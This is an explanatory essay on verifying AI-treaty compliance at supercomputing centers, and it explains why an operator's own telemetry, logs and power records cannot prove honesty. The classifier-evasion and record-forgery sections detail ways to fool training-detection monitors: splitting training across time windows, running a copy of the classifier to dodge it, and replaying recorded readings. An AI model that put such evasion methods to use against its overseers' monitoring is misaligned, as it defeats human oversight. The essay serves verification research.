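# Why a Computing Center's Own Monitoring Cannot Verify Its Operator

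## What a computing center records and whom the records were meant to catch

A supercomputing center houses thousands of computers that many people share, and its operator keeps detailed records of what the machines do. The operator uses them to charge projects for computer time, find faults, plan purchases and notice stolen passwords. If governments agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI), someone would have to check what each country's large computers were doing, and these records are the obvious evidence for a center to offer.

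Inspecting a computing center involves three parties. The operator runs the center and controls its hardware, software and staff. The inspector is the foreign or international party that needs convincing that the center keeps the rules. The inspected state is the government the operator answers to, and it could order the operator to falsify what it hands over. Engineers designed the center's records for a different situation, in which the operator is the party that wants to know the truth.

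### The shared machine

LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, is a fair example of the type. According to *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025), it has about 260,000 processor cores and 12,000 graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, which suits them to AI), and about 200 people use it each month. The processors sit in compute nodes, which are individual computers joined by a fast network so that hundreds of them can work on one problem.

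Users log in to an entrance machine and submit a short script to request, say, 64 GPUs for twelve hours. A program called the scheduler queues the request, picks the nodes and starts the work, which reads and writes files on storage that all the nodes share. On LUMI and many other machines, the scheduler is Slurm.

The standard description of this layout comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its Special Publication 800-223. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides a supercomputer into four zones: access, computing, data storage and management. The management zone runs the scheduler and holds the job logs, the settings of every node and the logs of the whole system. Ordinary users cannot access this zone directly, but administrators can, and they hold "root", an account that the operating system normally does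 not restrict. Depending on the site's configuration, root on a single compute node may amount to root on every system in the four zones. Administrators can also reach a node through a management circuit that works independently of the node's processor and operating system, and use it to switch the node off or install a different operating system remotely.

### The layers of telemetry

Telemetry means the measurements and event records a computing system produces about itself. A supercomputer has several layers of it, from the scheduler's job records down to electricity meter readings.

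The job record is the scheduler's entry for one piece of work, and the center's other records depend on it. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, part of the manual for Slurm, lists the basic contents: job name, user name, the nodes allocated, start and completion times, and whether the job ended properly. The scheduler writes the entry, and the site keeps it in a text file or an ordinary database. The job name is whatever the user typed. The site's settings determine what else is recorded, and a site can choose to collect no data on the resources a job consumed. By default, users see only their own entries, while root sees everyone's. An administrator who controls the file or database can edit it with everyday tools.

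Slurm can also save the script that launched each job, which would be more useful to an inspector than the name because it shows the commands. Nielsen (2026), in *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, told other Slurm users that the new release lets a site purge stored scripts, which had until then accumulated without limit and could slow the database. Purging them is sensible, but it also gives a center an innocent explanation for having no scripts from last spring.

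Besides job records, a computing center collects lower-level readings from its hardware. Processors count the instructions they execute and their memory accesses, while GPUs report how busy they are, how much memory is in use, their temperature and their power draw. Software on each node reads these numbers and passes them on. One widely used collector, the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service, can track hundreds of quantities, using a sampler on each node, aggregators that gather the samples, and a store that saves them. Administrators install the drivers and samplers and decide which readings to keep and how often to take them, so every value passes through software they control before it reaches the disk.

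Network switches count the traffic through each port, and file servers count reads and writes. These counts can reveal, for example, a long AI training job, which usually saves a copy of the unfinished model at intervals and so produces regular bursts of writing. The file system also records each file's owner, the time of its last change and sometimes a checksum. The administrators control these records too. They usually manage the switches from the management zone, and Guo and colleagues remark that a site cannot effectively separate administrators' privileges on the storage from their privileges on the machines that use it.

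Login and security logs record who tried to connect, from where, whether they succeeded, and which privileged commands they ran. The operating systems and login services write them, and the management zone collects them. A site may forward some of them to a security monitoring system outside the supercomputer. This gives a little more protection because the supercomputer's administrators may have no rights on the receiving machine, but the same organization normally owns both.

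Facilities engineers, rather than systems administrators, look after the last layer, facility power. Their building-management system collects readings from meters on the transformers, distribution panels and cooling plant. A systems administrator who wanted to hide a large job would have trouble altering these readings too, but the operator would have less trouble, since it employs both groups. The electricity company has its own billing meter, though in some countries the company also answers to the state. Readings from an inspector's own instruments would not depend on the operator or the electricity company. However, a meter on a whole building cannot distinguish one program's power use from another's.

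In practice the records are less complete than this inventory suggests, because logging slows the system and takes up storage. NIST's companion guide, Special Publication 800-234, adapts a general catalog of security controls to supercomputers. Its public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), advises sites to log the management zone in most detail, then the access zone, and to give the storage and computing zones lower priority. It lets sites log fewer types of events to protect performance where the risk is tolerable. It also warns that compute nodes without disks have nowhere to keep their logs if the central logging service fails. Putting the management zone first makes sense for catching intruders, because an intruder who reaches it controls the whole system. An inspector would want something close to the reverse order, because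 a forbidden computation would take place in the computing zone.

### From readings to a guess about the program

Application fingerprinting means inferring from telemetry which program ran, or at least what kind. File names are unreliable because a user who wants to mislead can change them. Researchers instead record known programs as they run, reduce each run to a set of features such as memory traffic or the pattern of messages between nodes, and train a classifier to match a new job to the known program it most resembles. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (Jakobsche and Ciorba, 2024) reviews several such methods, including one that drew its features from more than 700 system metrics. However, a program's behavior changes with its input, and another team found runs of the same application scattered over several clusters of similar runs. Jakobsche and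 Ciorba therefore examine the program file itself. They compute a "fuzzy hash", a short summary that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, and compare it with the summaries of known files. On 5,333 files from 92 applications, including some applications that were not in the training data and had to be labeled unknown, the method reached an average F1 score of 90% (a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications). No one had tried to disguise the files, which were scientific software that the University of Basel had installed on its own cluster, with the names of their internal functions intact.

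For an agreement on AI, the exact program a computer ran would probably matter less than which of three kinds of work it did. Training makes a model by processing enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, often on thousands of GPUs that must keep exchanging results. Inference uses a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, so the load varies with demand and a small group of GPUs can usually handle a request. Scientific simulation calculates how a physical system develops, such as the weather or a folding protein, and often needs more exact arithmetic than AI does. A treaty that capped the training of very large models might well leave inference and climate research alone, since hospitals and companies depend on inference and nobody objects to climate research. The inspector would then have to determine which kind of work was running on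 a machine that can do all three. The kinds can also overlap, because in some current training methods the model produces a great many answers and then learns from the good ones, and for much of that time the hardware is doing inference.

### The people the monitoring was built to catch

The threat analysis in SP 800-223 indicates whom a center worries about. In the access zone, the threat is outsiders who guess passwords or hijack a session. In the computing zone, it is users who spy on one another, write buggy software, or run applications that do not fit the machine's mission. In the management zone, it is a malicious user who tries to get in. Intruders did break into computing centers across Europe in May 2020, forcing machines in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom offline, as Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) recount in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*. To protect their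 own systems at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, they hid each user's processes, jobs and files from other users. Selected support staff can lift part of this restriction when they need to troubleshoot, and full administrators are exempt from it.

Both NIST documents address the threat of a rogue employee. Guo and colleagues list insider threats among the general dangers and mention that people with privileged access might deliberately upload malicious code. The 2025 draft of SP 800-234 warns that cutting back the logging of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting back other logging. It also asks administrators not to run ordinary computing jobs from their root accounts, though root may still schedule maintenance jobs. This restriction is "by policy", so it depends on administrators choosing to follow it.

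Two more controls in the draft address dishonest administrators. Both come from the general catalog, and the draft adds no supercomputer-specific advice about them. Separation of duties divides sensitive tasks so that no single person can both misuse the system and cover it up. The other control protects audit records against unauthorized access, change and deletion. But the operator decides who is authorized, so an administrator who deletes a week of job records on management's orders can still comply with the control.

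The final text of NIST's guide, which Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published in May 2026, is intended for security managers, compliance officers, system administrators and the program managers responsible for securing such machines. These readers are the operator's own staff, or nearly so. The guide is meant to help them defend the center, so its lack of advice on protecting an inspector from them is not an oversight.

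One case of insider misuse occurred at Sarov, the closed Russian city where the Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapon. In February 2018 the nuclear research institute there reported "an attempt at unauthorized use" of its equipment for personal needs, including mining, which means earning cryptocurrency by having computers solve mathematical puzzles, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*. Three employees went before the Sarov court, which sent one of them, Andrei Rybkin, to a penal colony for three years and three months, gave another a suspended sentence and fined the third. The court materials described mostly night-time activity on unused computers between May and September 2017, with damage of about $17,700, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) reported.

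Accounts differ on which computers the men used. Most news reports name the institute's supercomputer, but the court's press service spoke of unused work computers on the institute's local network, according to Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019). It is therefore unclear whether the men had to get past a supercomputer's scheduler and its job records. They do seem to have escaped detection for a while, since a defense lawyer said that his clients had written special software to avoid it and had mined some bitcoin before anyone stopped them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019).

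How the miners were caught matters more for an inspector. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, the security department received an alert when the supercomputer, which normally ran on an isolated network, was connected to the internet, and the Federal Security Service then heard of it. If that is right, the miners were caught because mining needs an outside connection. Training an AI model doesn't need one once the data are inside the building, so this kind of alarm would not have detected a forbidden training run, however long it lasted.

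Newer tools examine the software itself more closely. SIREN, which Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues tested on LUMI between December 2024 and March 2025, uses a Linux feature to load extra code into each program as it starts. That code records the program file's location, the libraries it uses and the compiler that built it, computes fuzzy hashes, and sends everything to a central database. Twelve volunteers ran 13,448 jobs with SIREN during the trial. One program's name and location revealed nothing about what it was, but SIREN matched it to a known program, icon, with a perfect score on all six similarity measures. The libraries it loaded suggested climate and weather work.

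SIREN is impressive at identifying programs whatever users name their files, but it has gaps. It misses programs that contain all their own libraries, and programs in containers (sealed software packages that include their own environment). In the trial it also covered only the jobs of users who had switched it on. A center could close some of these gaps by making the tool compulsory. But the center's staff would still run the receiver and own the database, and Jakobsche and colleagues have no reason to treat the staff as a threat. They are concerned with users who depart from the purpose of an allocation, and they cite several cases of cryptocurrency mining, including Sarov.

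I think catching its own rogue administrator and satisfying an inspector are problems with little in common, so a center that can do the first may still lack most of what it needs for the second.

A lone employee has to hide the activity from colleagues. A second administrator may notice the unusual process, the employee may not have access to the log server, and the facilities engineers have no reason to help. The employee is also limited to spare capacity, such as idle machines at night. When the employer finds out, it calls the police, as the Sarov institute's security department in effect did.

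A dishonest institution employs the people who run all of those safeguards. Management can give the forbidden job an ordinary name and a proper allocation in the middle of the day, tell both administrators to leave it alone, and have the log server's owner remove any traces afterwards. Unlike someone acting alone, the institution runs the risk that one of the several people who must know about the job will talk. That risk, which does not depend on the telemetry, is a real deterrent in some countries but a weak one in others.

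### Hashes and signatures

Two cryptographic tools can make records harder to alter after the fact. The first is the hash, or more exactly the cryptographic hash: a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives it too. Unlike a fuzzy hash, it changes completely when the input changes at all. With the common method SHA-256, changing one letter to a capital does this (only the first sixteen characters appear here):

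```
hello  ->  2cf24dba5fb0a30e...
Hello  ->  185f8db32271fe25...
```

SP 800-223 recommends hashing as a check on stored data: take the hash at the start, take it again later, and a match means that the file is the same. This works for an operator guarding against intruders. An administrator who holds both the file and the hash can simply replace both. For an inspector, then, the hash is useful only if the operator hands it over early. The operator can keep the file itself private, and any later edit will show as soon as the inspector compares the two. (If the record is so short that an inspector could guess its contents and test each guess, the operator mixes in a long random number first.)

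The second tool, the digital signature, ties a message to whoever holds a particular key. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone can check it with the public key:

```
"Job 4127 used 64 GPUs"   + signature  ->  valid
"Job 4127 used 640 GPUs"  + same signature  ->  invalid
```

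The inspector now knows that the key holder signed the first sentence and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is just as valid if job 4127 really used 640 GPUs and the operator signed the smaller number.

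## The inspected operator as adversary, and where it can change the record

The operator in that last example signed a record of 64 GPUs for a job that used 640. It could also have run a second job and kept no record of it. So an inspector needs to establish both correctness (the records describe the declared work truthfully) and completeness (the records omit no work).

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for permitted purposes. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the material and sites that each state had declared, but then undeclared material and activities came to light at undeclared sites in some states. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the agency responded in 1993 with a program to check that declarations were complete as well as correct,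 and a stronger model agreement followed in 1997. Completeness is still harder to check than correctness. The IAEA acknowledges in an article that inspectors cannot check it effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, even when that state is under suspicion.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to computing. Its inspector has to confirm that declared work is what the operator claims and obeys the rules, that known data centers do no undeclared work, and that the state has no hidden data centers. A cheater needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the weakest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check succeeds. Even perfect evidence about every declared job would not show whether there was undeclared work or a hidden data center. A center's own records can't reveal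 a hidden data center elsewhere, but they are supposed to help an inspector check all the work done in a known one.

### An operator with a government behind it

Research papers often call the operator the prover and the inspector the verifier. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies and has some of the best hackers in the world.

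If the electricity company, the center's auditor and the developer of its monitoring software are all domestic, this assumption requires the inspector to count them as one party, even if they look independent. Matching statements from two of them are then worth no more than a statement from one. Cankaya also treats every digital chip that the inspector's own side did not make as untrusted, even after someone has examined it.

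The operator may distrust the inspector too. In Cankaya's worst case, the inspector represents a government and its companies, which would like to steal the operator's models, code and data. An honest operator therefore has a good reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its machines and offer them records instead, but a dishonest operator can give the same reason.

Most operators probably don't behave this way, but two rival governments would have to rely on the agreement while each suspects the other of doing so. Nuclear inspectors likewise plan for a state that may try to deceive them.

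### The cheater that wants to stay hidden

Even a powerful operator usually has something to lose from exposure. Aumann and Lindell (2010) modeled this mathematically in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. Cryptographers had mostly studied opponents that follow the rules but snoop and opponents that will do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, which will break any rule but would rather not get caught. They had business, politics and diplomacy in mind, where exposure brings embarrassment and a loss of reputation.

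Their central quantity is the deterrence factor ε, a number between 0 and 1. If an adversary's strategy would let it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. The bound includes p because an adversary that cheats only 1% of the time can be caught cheating at most 1% of the time.

Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements and states the condition for deterrence:

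```
chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating
```

Suppose a cheater gains 10 units from a secret training run and loses 50 if exposed. Cheating becomes an expected loss once the chance of detection passes 20%. If the inspector finds the run early enough to stop it, the cheater also loses the 10 units, and the threshold falls to about 17%. Aumann and Lindell make a similar distinction between rules that let a caught cheater keep what it learned and stricter rules that leave it with nothing. A government that has finished training a model can keep a copy even if it is caught, so late detection is worth less than early detection.

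The condition makes inspection look feasible, because a 20% chance of detection is much easier to arrange than certainty. In practice, nobody knows the three quantities. The IAEA's glossary describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and states only that better detection deters more.

Deniability also weakens the condition, because deterrence depends on the chance that the inspector will both detect cheating and be able to prove it. As Cankaya points out, an inspector cannot tell from a mismatch in the data alone whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. Computing centers produce plenty of innocent mismatches, so an operator that cheats can plausibly claim that its own are innocent too. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that existing secure logging systems lost up to 98% of their entries under heavy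 load. Their own system, Nitro, lost almost none, but an operator using an older system could blame missing entries on heavy load.

An inspector who has only the operator's records is in an even worse position, because the operator largely decides what there is to detect. The chance of detection then depends on the operator's own mistakes and on leaks by its staff. Heavier penalties do little to help, because the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection, which may be close to zero.

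### One classifier, two opponents

The fingerprinting studies described earlier used undisguised programs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether the ordinary readings from NVIDIA's GPUs are enough to tell AI training from other work, even when someone tries to disguise the program.

They took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the rest of the computer. Taking these readings doesn't noticeably slow the work, and they contain none of the model, its code or its data. The dataset covers 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours in total, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference.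 The remaining 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle GPUs.

The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data, vote on the answer. It uses 166 numbers that summarize half a minute of readings, such as the average power, how regularly the power rises and falls, and how fast the memory fills up. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the other work. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs doing honest inference would produce about 30 false alarms in any half-minute, so an inspector would have to look for GPUs that are flagged repeatedly, and even that would fail if the errors cluster in particular programs. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on each GPU model after leaving that model out of the training data, accuracy was always at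 least 99.4%.

Over five rounds, they then invented new disguises for training and retrained the classifier on them after each round, trying 20 families of disguise in all. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected when it had been trained only on undisguised work, and when it had been trained on other disguises but not the one being tested.

| Round | Disguise | Caught with no disguises in the training data | Caught with other disguises in the training data |
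|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slowing or interrupting the training | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using little memory, or imitating mining or simulation | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining earlier disguises, or adding long idle periods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training over linked GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
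| 5 | Attacks designed with a copy of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

Once trained on a particular disguise, the classifier caught it every time. The fifth round was the hardest because the evader could study the classifier from round four. In one trick, the evader ran four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second windows, so that training filled less than half of each. In another, it ran a copy of the classifier alongside the work, trained while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to something else when the estimate rose. Such tricks escaped the round-four classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other attacks of this kind, the classifier still caught only 43% of runs in the most difficult family, in which the evader heavily diluted a light form of training that adjusts only a few of a model's numbers.

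Rahman and Tajdari attribute the classifier's success to the energy that training requires. Training runs the model forward, as inference does, then works backward to calculate how to adjust it. The backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward step, so training needs about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. An evader can spread that energy use over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but cannot do the same training without it.

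The experiments were small compared with anything a treaty would cover. No run used more than eight GPUs, all in one machine, whereas Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips working for several months. The disguises were written in a standard AI programming framework, and an evader who wrote custom low-level code might do better. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training runs to be easier to recognize because the GPUs have to exchange so much data, and their results with several GPUs give some support for this.

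All of this concerns a tenant, a customer who rents GPUs and controls only the programs that run on them. The cloud company controls the operating system and takes the readings, so a "not training" verdict is good evidence that the tenant is innocent. The classifier gives that verdict to about 97% of non-training work and only 1.1% of training, which makes it about 88 times as likely if the tenant is innocent. An inspector who initially put the chance of training at one in ten could lower it to about one in 800. If the training is disguised in the way that is hardest to detect, the verdict is only about 1.7 times as likely from an innocent tenant, assuming the false alarm rate stays the same, so it is weak evidence.

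Rahman and Tajdari also consider an opponent that owns the hardware and controls all the software on it. This operator can send the classifier readings it recorded during real inference. The classifier will then output "not training" about 97% of the time whether or not the GPUs are training a model, so the inspector's estimate stays at one in ten. The same algorithm, with the same tested accuracy, gives the inspector strong evidence about a tenant but none about an operator that forges the readings whenever it cheats.

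When the operator is the adversary, the two researchers require three protections in the hardware. The monitor must get its readings by a path that the operator cannot alter. A key inside the chip must sign the readings sent to the inspector, with a safeguard against resending old ones. And the machine must prove that it is running the genuine monitoring program, since an operator could otherwise install a version that labels everything as inference. The 98.2% figure depends on these protections, and whether chips can provide them is a separate question. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) starts from the view that today's GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and instead looks for traces of activity in how long calculations and memory accesses take.

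### From the chip to the inspector's desk

For example, an inspector might receive a reading that GPU 3 in node 118 drew 652 watts at 2:05. A sensor in the hardware measures the power, and the GPU's built-in software passes the number to a driver on the node. A sampler picks it up, and an aggregator collects it with thousands of others and writes it to a database. Weeks later, a staff member extracts the month's readings and sends the inspector a file. The operator controls every step after the sensor, and its engineers have physical access to the sensor, so it has three opportunities to change the record.

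The operator can falsify data during collection, before it is stored. A modified driver or sampler could falsely report 90 watts, or repeat values from another job. A misleading job name has the same effect. The database then stores the false entry unchanged, so anyone who later checks it for edits will find none.

**Edited storage.** Someone can change or delete a true number after the system stores it, but they must then do the same to backups and to any totals the center has already calculated from it. Most people probably think of this method first, and it is the one that cryptography handles best.

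The operator can keep a job out of the record by running it on nodes where no collector is active. Administrators can take nodes out of the scheduler's list and start a different operating system on them through the management circuit. The operator then has no readings to falsify or delete, and in its database a node without readings looks much like one switched off for repairs.

Altering how data is collected mainly damages the record's correctness, and leaving work unrecorded damages its completeness. Editing stored data can damage correctness by changing an entry or completeness by removing one.

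### What a tamper-evident log protects

A tamper-evident log is a record in which later changes show. The classic design is that of Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. It begins with a chain of hashes, in which each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash(entry 1)
h2 = hash(h1, entry 2)
h3 = hash(h2, entry 3)
```

Changing entry 1 changes h1, and therefore h2 and h3. An inspector who already holds h3 can use that one short value to detect a change to any entry so far, or to their order.

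The chain alone doesn't stop an intruder from changing entry 1 and recalculating everything that follows. Schneier and Kelsey therefore add a secret key that changes after each entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same key. The logging machine uses it to stamp the latest hash, replaces it with the hash of the key, and destroys the old version. Recovering an earlier key from a later one is practically impossible, so an intruder who breaks in on Thursday finds Thursday's key but cannot forge Wednesday's stamps. Cryptographers call this forward integrity. The intruder can still delete Wednesday's entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap. *EmLog* (2017) reviews earlier methods, including some that change the key at fixed intervals instead.

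Unlike an intruder, an operator has access from the first day. If it keeps a copy of the first key, it can calculate all the later ones and stamp a rewritten log. Nitro, a fast modern system from Zhao and colleagues, has the same limit in its definition of security. They count a log as unaltered if the attacker changed only entries made after it gained full control of the machine, and they assume that it could not read the secret keys before then. An operator with full control from the start can therefore change every entry without violating the definition. Nitro was designed to catch intruders, so this isn't a flaw in it.

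An outside copy of the latest hash helps more. If the inspector receives one every hour, the operator can rewrite only the entries made since the last copy, whatever keys it has kept. The logging scheme in *Accountability of Things* (2023) uses a hash chain to protect entries that are waiting for the next batch, but this protection relies on the device overwriting old values. An operator that has saved the last value it sent can build a different chain from that point.

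Keeping outside copies is cheap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that logs the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The system chains the log entries, condenses each batch into a 32-byte value and posts that value on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can rewrite. With a hundred entries to a batch, posting the values for 100,000 entries cost $2.30. In the paper's tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It also exposed attempts to show different histories to different people.

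The limits of such systems have changed little since Schneier and Kelsey's design. They wrote that once an attacker controls the machine, it "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". If the sampler writes 90 watts for a GPU that draws 652, for example, the log will preserve the false reading. Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise cannot guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over are true, and they explicitly exclude completeness from their goals because events may never reach the recorder. A tamper-evident log with prompt outside copies therefore closes most of the second opening but does not affect the other two.

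The log is useful to an inspector mainly because it forces the operator to commit to its figures early. An operator that falsifies its figures must choose the false ones within the hour, before it knows which week the inspector will ask about or what other evidence will turn up. Without the hashes, it could wait for the inspector's questions and then edit the records accordingly.

### A hypothetical center with 8,000 GPUs

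The following example is invented. A center has 8,000 GPUs, and the agreement obliges it to declare all AI training. For 30 days, 2,000 of the GPUs train a model that the operator does not declare, while the other 6,000 do ordinary declared work. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the hidden run comes to:

```
2,000 GPUs × 30 days × 24 hours = 1.44 million GPU-hours
1.44 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations
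```

Rahman and Tajdari note that a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023 to January 2025. The hidden run uses about a fiftieth of that many operations, and the whole center would need about a year to reach the threshold. The run has enough chips to count as large-scale under Baker and colleagues' definition, but it is too short. Whether cheating on this scale would matter depends on the agreement, and Cankaya leaves open how much hidden work would be consequential.

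In version A, the operator declares the 2,000 GPUs idle. In version B, it declares that they ran a scientific simulation. The table shows how the operator would have to change its own records in each case.

| Operator's record | Version A: declared idle | Version B: declared as simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Job records | No entries for the 2,000 GPUs | False entries with an ordinary user and a simulation program |
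| Scripts and program files | Nothing to show | A genuine simulation script and program |
| GPU readings | Replaced with readings from idle GPUs | Replaced with readings from a real simulation |
| Network and storage counters | Reduced to almost nothing | Similar totals, with a different pattern over time |
| Building's power readings | Reduced by nearly all the power the training used | Little or no change |

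In either version all five kinds of record could agree, because the operator writes all five. Version A mostly leaves work unrecorded, so the operator has less to invent. Electricity use could expose it, since 2,000 busy GPUs use far more than 2,000 idle ones. The facilities engineers would have to join the scheme, and so would the electricity company if the inspector can see its bills. The operator would also need to explain why it left a quarter of an expensive machine unused for a month.

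Version B relies on altered collection. Like training, a large simulation uses a lot of power, exchanges data between nodes and writes big files, so the operator can leave much of the evidence as it is, and the facilities engineers don't need to know anything. The operator must replace the GPU readings, because a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's would probably detect training in the real ones. Version B also creates a problem that version A avoids, because a month of simulation on 2,000 GPUs ought to produce results, and an inspector can ask to see them and to talk to the scientist who wanted them.

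### Is a consistent forgery too hard?

A skeptic may object that no operator could keep falsifying the record. In the example, 2,000 GPUs with nine readings a second each would produce about 47 billion values in 30 days. Those values have to be consistent with the job records, network counters and power meters, and an operator that cheats covertly may be caught after a single mistake.

The physical links between records are real, and Rahman and Tajdari measured one of them. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer, compared the power that the GPU reported with the power that a smart plug measured at the wall, and collected 13,571 pairs of readings. For the 13 workloads without any disguise, the relation was:

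```
power at the wall ≈ 0.97 × power reported by the GPU + 76 watts
```

Some of the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy. This widened the gap between the power measured at the plug and the power reported by the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The extra power use showed up at the plug but not in the GPU's own readings. Anyone who falsified only the GPU readings would risk the same kind of mismatch.

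But the smart plug belonged to the researchers. An operator that owns both meters can use the formula to calculate a wall reading that matches a false GPU reading. For a false GPU reading of 300 watts, it would record about 367 watts at the wall, plus some random variation. The formula is typically off by 38 watts even for honest work, so the forgery does not have to be exact.

Instead of using a formula, the operator could often run a real simulation for a day on the same machines, record everything, and reuse the recordings with new dates and small variations. Genuine recordings already contain the right relations between power, temperature, memory and network traffic. A program would produce all 47 billion values, so their number is no great obstacle. Cankaya warns that a state can rehearse its attacks in secret on a replica of the inspection system. An operator could similarly run the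 inspector's own consistency tests on its forged records, revising the records until they pass.

Comparing an operator's records can expose a hurried or careless forger. Hourly hashes leave little time to repair mistakes, and every extra record is another chance to make one. An accomplice may also reveal the forgery, although Baker and colleagues caution that this depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. An inspector should compare the records, because a contradiction is a good reason to investigate. But if all the records come from the operator, their agreement may only mean that it forged them carefully. With a power meter that the operator cannot tamper with, forged records would also have to match a number that the operator didn't write.

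## What happened when export licenses relied on the foreign operator's logs

The United States has tried relying on a foreign operator's records without any instruments of its own to check them against. Supercomputers can help design nuclear weapons, so the US government controlled their export starting in the 1980s. For sensitive destinations, the Commerce Department could make a license conditional on a security safeguard plan, in which the buyer (the "end user" in the rules) promised to use the computer only for approved civilian work and to keep logs of what it ran.

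The United States had some leverage that an inspector under an AI agreement might lack, because the end user had asked for the machine and the United States could refuse to sell it another. The logs should therefore have been more likely to work here than under such an agreement.

### What the end user signed

The standard plan has fifteen clauses. The table summarizes the main ones from *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a page that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published after a rule change in 2006.

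| Clause | Requirement | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | Use the computer only for approved work, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to carry them | End user |
| 4–5 | Do not move or upgrade it without US permission | End user |
| 6 | Keep it in a secure building | End user |
| 7 | Run software that admits only authorized people, detects attempts at unauthorized access, writes usage logs and protects the accounting and audit system | End user |
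| 8 | Inspect programs and logs, remove forbidden programs, approve users, control passwords and keep the logs for at least two years | End user's security staff |
| 9–10 | Keep out nationals of listed countries, and allow no remote use without US permission | End user |
| 12 | Report any security breach at once to the exporter | End user |
| 13 | Have two years of usage data ready for US review | End user's security staff |
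| 14 | Admit US inspectors at short notice to analyze programs, check logs and verify users | US officials, with the end user's data |

Clause 14 lets inspectors arrive with little warning and examine any program that has run on the machine. But the logs they would check come from the end user's software, and the end user's staff have had up to two years to edit them. The plan doesn't require anyone to send a copy of each log entry out of the building as the computer writes it, so all three ways described earlier of changing a record remain possible.

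The plan makes more sense against a different cheater, such as a scientist at an honest weather institute who lends computer time to a missile laboratory. The security staff would have good reason to find and remove that program. But if the institute itself is working for the missile laboratory, clause 8 puts the same staff in charge of the evidence. Clause 12 has a further weakness, because the company that receives the breach reports also hopes to sell the end user its next computer. Most commercial end users did not have to accept the full list and only had to certify that they would use the machine properly.

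Earlier plans were stricter. *High-Performance Computing*, a joint American and Russian paper by Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), describes the plan then in force for computers above 195 million theoretical operations per second, a speed any modern phone far exceeds. The plan banned connections to networks or remote terminals. It also required daily inspection of the usage logs and a record of how each program ran, including its processor use and its input and output. Even so, Goodman and colleagues thought such logs could give only a general idea of how a machine was used, and could not identify the problem a program was solving.

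By the late 1990s the government could choose from up to 36 license conditions, according to *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the Cox report, which a select committee of the US House of Representatives published in 1999. One condition required an independent consultant to audit the end user every quarter, checking both how the computer was used and the safeguards themselves. The consultant came from outside, but would still have started from the end user's logs.

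### Who read them

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how officials were using these powers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), Commerce officials said they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They also said that they had made no short-notice visits, that they did no remote monitoring, and that monitoring the safeguard plans was ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

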